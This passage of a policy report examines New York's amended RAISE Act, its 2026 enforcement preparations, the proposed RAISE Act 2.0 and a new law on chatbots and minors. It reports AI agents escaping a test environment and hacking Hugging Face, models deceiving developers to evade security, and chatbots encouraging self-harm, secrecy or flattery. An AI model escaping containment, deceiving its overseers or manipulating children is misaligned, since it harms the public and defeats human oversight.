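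Under the amended Act, a developer has to report stolen model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The 72-hour deadline that legislators fought for therefore doesn't start until someone has been hurt or killed. The developer would also have to report the theft if the model itself had deceived it to get around security, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attorney general could fine a large developer that had ignored the security practices in its own framework, but would first have to find out about the theft. DFS might be able to close this gap with its power to add reporting requirements.

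The second case is a startup that has spent $2 billion on computing to train a frontier model and has almost no revenue. Under the passed bill, it would have been a large developer, subject to every duty and the full fines. Under the amended Act, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report when it releases a model, on matters such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to have a safety framework, publish risk assessments, or register with DFS.

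The startup also faces no fine or other penalty under the Act for ignoring its duties, because the section on violations applies only to large frontier developers. That changes the year after its revenue passes $500 million, or sooner if it belongs to a group of companies that together earn that much. The biggest AI companies are well over that threshold, and MultiState thought that both versions covered the most advanced developers. The exemption still covers a company that has built a powerful model but not yet sold it, although a stolen model is just as dangerous whether or not it has customers.

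### Verdicts on the deal

City & State called the new rules "watered down" in its headline, while Gounardes told the same outlet that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Both descriptions can be defended, because City & State was comparing the deal with the bill passed in June and Gounardes was comparing it with other states' laws, which in December 2025 meant essentially California's. New York's deadline is shorter, its repeat fines are higher and its regulator has more power, but California's law protects whistleblowers and took effect a year earlier. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so Gounardes's claim now has to be judged against that law too.

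Bores made the narrower claim that the deal had gone beyond SB 53 and shown that California's law was "merely a first step". The deal did go beyond SB 53, but only a little. Berman and Oberfield concluded that New York's law did not go substantively further than California's. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the two sponsors listed what New York had added to California's rules but not what they had given up.

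OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Tech:NYC (2025), which had lobbied for alignment with California, welcomed it. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that the two states' laws should be a starting point for legislation.

On 15 December the Tech Oversight Project, which had helped organise the parents' letter, asked Hochul not to weaken the bill. Five days later it declared victory. In its statement it praised the new state office, which the deal had added, but didn't mention the loss of the release ban.

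### Did the letter change the terms?

In the same statement, the Tech Oversight Project credited parents with helping push the bill "over the finish line". This is the most direct claim that parents influenced the outcome, and it comes from a group with an obvious interest in making it. Axios, City & State, Andrews, and Berman and Oberfield all described the deal as the result of bargaining between the governor and legislators under industry pressure, and none mentioned the letter.

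The deal's terms don't suggest that the parents influenced it either. It dropped the rule against releasing dangerous models, which they had praised. Legislators won a 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and disclosure of owners, none of which the parents had requested. The deal also created a new bureaucracy, although the parents had assured Hochul that the bill would not.

Hochul presented the law as protecting people from AI's harms, but her office had been using similar language before the letter arrived. In a statement Axios published on 11 December, her spokesperson talked about laws to protect "children, families, and consumers".

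The parents may have had more effect on whether the governor signed at all. People close to the talks had thought a veto likely if neither side gave way, and a veto would have been harder to defend a week after a public appeal from parents who had lost children. But the students' article, calls to the governor's office and the sponsors' own bargaining came in the same week, and the letter's effect can't be separated from theirs.

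## The law in 2026: preparing for enforcement, and a separate law on chatbots and children

The amendments that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 gave New York nine months to prepare before the RAISE Act applied to anyone. For most of that time, the new office in the Department of Financial Services had no full-time employee of its own.

### An office, a portal and an enforcement unit

The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will have to read the safety plans of some of the best-funded companies in the world, but it got a late start. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September. He became deputy director in charge of putting the Act into effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, according to Spangler's *NYS'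 new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the Act, and the state promised more hires in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have to register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out that the state's announcement didn't name any company the law covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) took OpenAI and Anthropic to be among those covered. A spokesperson wouldn't give specifics on how the state would act against a company that failed to register. Chip Dispatch mentioned no draft regulations, so it was still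 unclear whether DIGIT would use its power to ask companies for more than the Act requires.

On the same day, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Shanklin (2026) wrote in *New York will independently test AI models* that the centre would check companies' work instead of taking their word for it. However, the Act doesn't let the attorney general sue a company for refusing to let outsiders test a model. The centre may therefore be limited to models already on the market and whatever else companies choose to share.

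Attorney General Letitia James announced a new enforcement unit a week later. The unit, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. It was still hiring in mid-November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). In September, James's office had publicized a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous AI development. New York left California's whistleblower protections out of the Act, so those workers must rely on the state's general labor law.

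Members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT. Companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public won't be able to read them but will get an annual summary.

### Hochul's harder line

When she introduced Gilman, Hochul said the state could also look into an AI "kill switch", a way for a company or the government to turn off a model in an emergency. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had made similar proposals. Over the summer, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had proposed requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

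Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a "significant about-face" for a governor who had watered down the RAISE Act less than a year before. Hochul's tone had changed, but she was exploring an idea and didn't offer to restore the release ban she had negotiated away.

Several things had changed since December. In July a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share. According to Spangler, this was one of several cases in which agents hacked other companies. Anthropic also said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Then, in early September, executives of several major AI companies called for an industrywide slowdown. A governor can ask for tougher rules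 much more easily when the people she would be regulating say they are worried too. Hochul was also running for re-election and had made reining in Big Tech a main theme of her campaign. She won easily in November.

The amended Act might not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control of a frontier model and theft of its weights both have to be reported only if someone is hurt or killed, and the separate rule on models that deceive their developers may not have applied. The passed bill was more likely to cover the break-in, because agents that escape a test and hack another company arguably provide the "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk that it required. Hochul's redline removed this wording.

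At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, whether or not they have any sales. This would close the gap for rich startups that the revenue test left open, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These companies would have to:

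- tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research they have automated;
- report significant increases in risk or in research automation within 72 hours;
- let independent examiners, licensed by the state, evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. This would do much of what the release ban was meant to do, with a judge deciding each case. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, fines would run to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a company could no longer treat them as a minor expense.

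Ben Snyder of Encode, the advocacy group that had backed the original bill, thought the examiners were among the most important parts. He told StateScoop that outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face incident had limited access to company information and only a few days to work with it. The most radical provision would let DIGIT limit the computing power a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Opponents will probably object, with some justification, that "necessary" is as vague as "unreasonable risk" was. It's also unclear how a New York office would enforce a limit on computers in Texas.

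In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislature's two-year term expires at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January.

### Does the 10^26 threshold still reach the leading models?

The amended Act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed less than this. The AI Alliance was right to warn in 2025 that the threshold was a bad proxy for risk.

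Some duties fall on the company as a whole. A developer that has trained even one model above the line is a frontier developer, and if it also passes the revenue test, it must register with DIGIT and publish and follow a safety framework. Kaplan's "most" implies that some Claude models crossed the line, so Anthropic should still have these duties.

Other duties depend on the model. The Act requires a report at release only for a new frontier model, and the risk assessments that the largest developers must summarise also concern frontier models. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to what a frontier model might contribute to. So if Anthropic released a very capable model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, New York wouldn't require a report on it. If the company then lost control of the model and someone was hurt, the clause on loss of control wouldn't apply. Anthropic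 publishes safety reports on its main models anyway, but the Act wouldn't require many of them.

A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the Act, however capable those models were. That is unlikely for the biggest developers in 2027, but it becomes more likely each year as training methods improve.

The bill the legislature passed used the same number. Its distillation clause would have covered some cheaper models made from a larger one, but not models that were cheaper because of better training methods. Legislators could lower the threshold without burdening many small firms, since the revenue test would still limit the heaviest duties to large companies. Or they could define a frontier model by what it can do, which is closer to the worry but harder to measure. DIGIT can recommend such a change in its annual report, but a regulator can't normally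 change a number in a statute by rulemaking.

### The law on chatbots and minors

On 28 October 2026, Hochul signed a separate law that deals with chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, a problem the measures above would do little to address. It adds an article called "Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors" to the state's business law. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored it with Assemblymember Alex Bores and developed it with the attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

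Despite the word "companion" in its title, the law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and also customer service bots and research or technical tools if they can't discuss anything else. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. A chatbot talking to a minor may not endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It may not encourage a child to keep conversations secret or to avoid getting help from adults. It also may not produce sexually explicit material, pretend to be human, flatter the user, offer personal opinions, or use personal information that the child gave it more than twelve hours earlier.

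The law also affects adults, because a company may offer these features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. It can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. An adult in New York who won't go through an age check should therefore get the children's version. The company must offer at least one way to prove age that either doesn't rely on a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

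The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. She can also ask a court for an injunction, even before a violation has happened. In December 2025, the parents wrote that the state would keep a model that encourages self-harm off the market until the company fixed it, and this law comes much closer to that than the RAISE Act did. The attorney general can act over a single conversation with one child, without showing a risk of 100 deaths.

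The law's weakness is its breadth. The Business Council of New York State argued in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported. "Ban" is too strong, because a company can offer children a plainer chatbot. But the list forbids a chatbot to imply that it has a professional relationship or an authority role with a child, which could be awkward for a tutoring program. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, said in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several categories were broadly worded or undefined, and that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and banned behaviour began. The attorney general can write rules to clarify this, though the law was due to start only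 two months after Hochul signed it.

The Tech Oversight Project, which had helped organise the parents' letter, was involved here too. It urged lawmakers to act in the week of the final votes. After the Assembly had passed the bill unanimously on 5 June, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) told Hochul that she should "sign it as passed", much as the parents had asked her to do with the RAISE Act. More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners had endorsed the bill. Bores said on the day of the vote that lawmakers could no longer look New York parents in the eyes and tell them that the legislature was not taking their children's safety seriously. (He lost his congressional primary later that month.)

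Hochul took almost five months to sign the bill, and in October Gonzalez (2026) was still writing, in *New York still needs more AI regulation*, that it was up to the governor. This time Hochul seems to have accepted the bill as it stood. The reports by Levy, Yanes (2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*) and LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) mention no agreed amendments, and all three give the start date in the bill's text, 1 January 2027, but Chip Dispatch gives 1 June 2027. That may be an error, but a deal to delay the law would also explain it. The legislature would then have to pass a chapter amendment in 2027.

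At the signing, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam also died after using one, called the law "a significant step forward".

### The federal threat, and Illinois

President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025, the day before the parents sent their letter. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

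An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides the states. In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft such a law, but told them to exempt child safety protections. The new chatbot law is therefore a less obvious target than the RAISE Act, although a company could still challenge it in court.

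In September 2026 Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official told Spangler in reply that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, and that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. There was little sign by then that federal rules would replace the state laws, and Levy wrote in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. The November reports in Chip Dispatch and EconoTimes on the portal and the enforcement unit didn't mention a lawsuit against the RAISE Act, and the state was still telling companies to register by 1 January.

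The White House's complaint about a patchwork of state laws has since become a little stronger, because Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute groups it with California's and New York's as a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But SB 315 also requires independent audits of companies' safety compliance, according to Chip Dispatch. New York's legislators removed audits from the RAISE Act before passing it, but developers that operate in both states will have to pay for them from 2027 because of the Illinois law.
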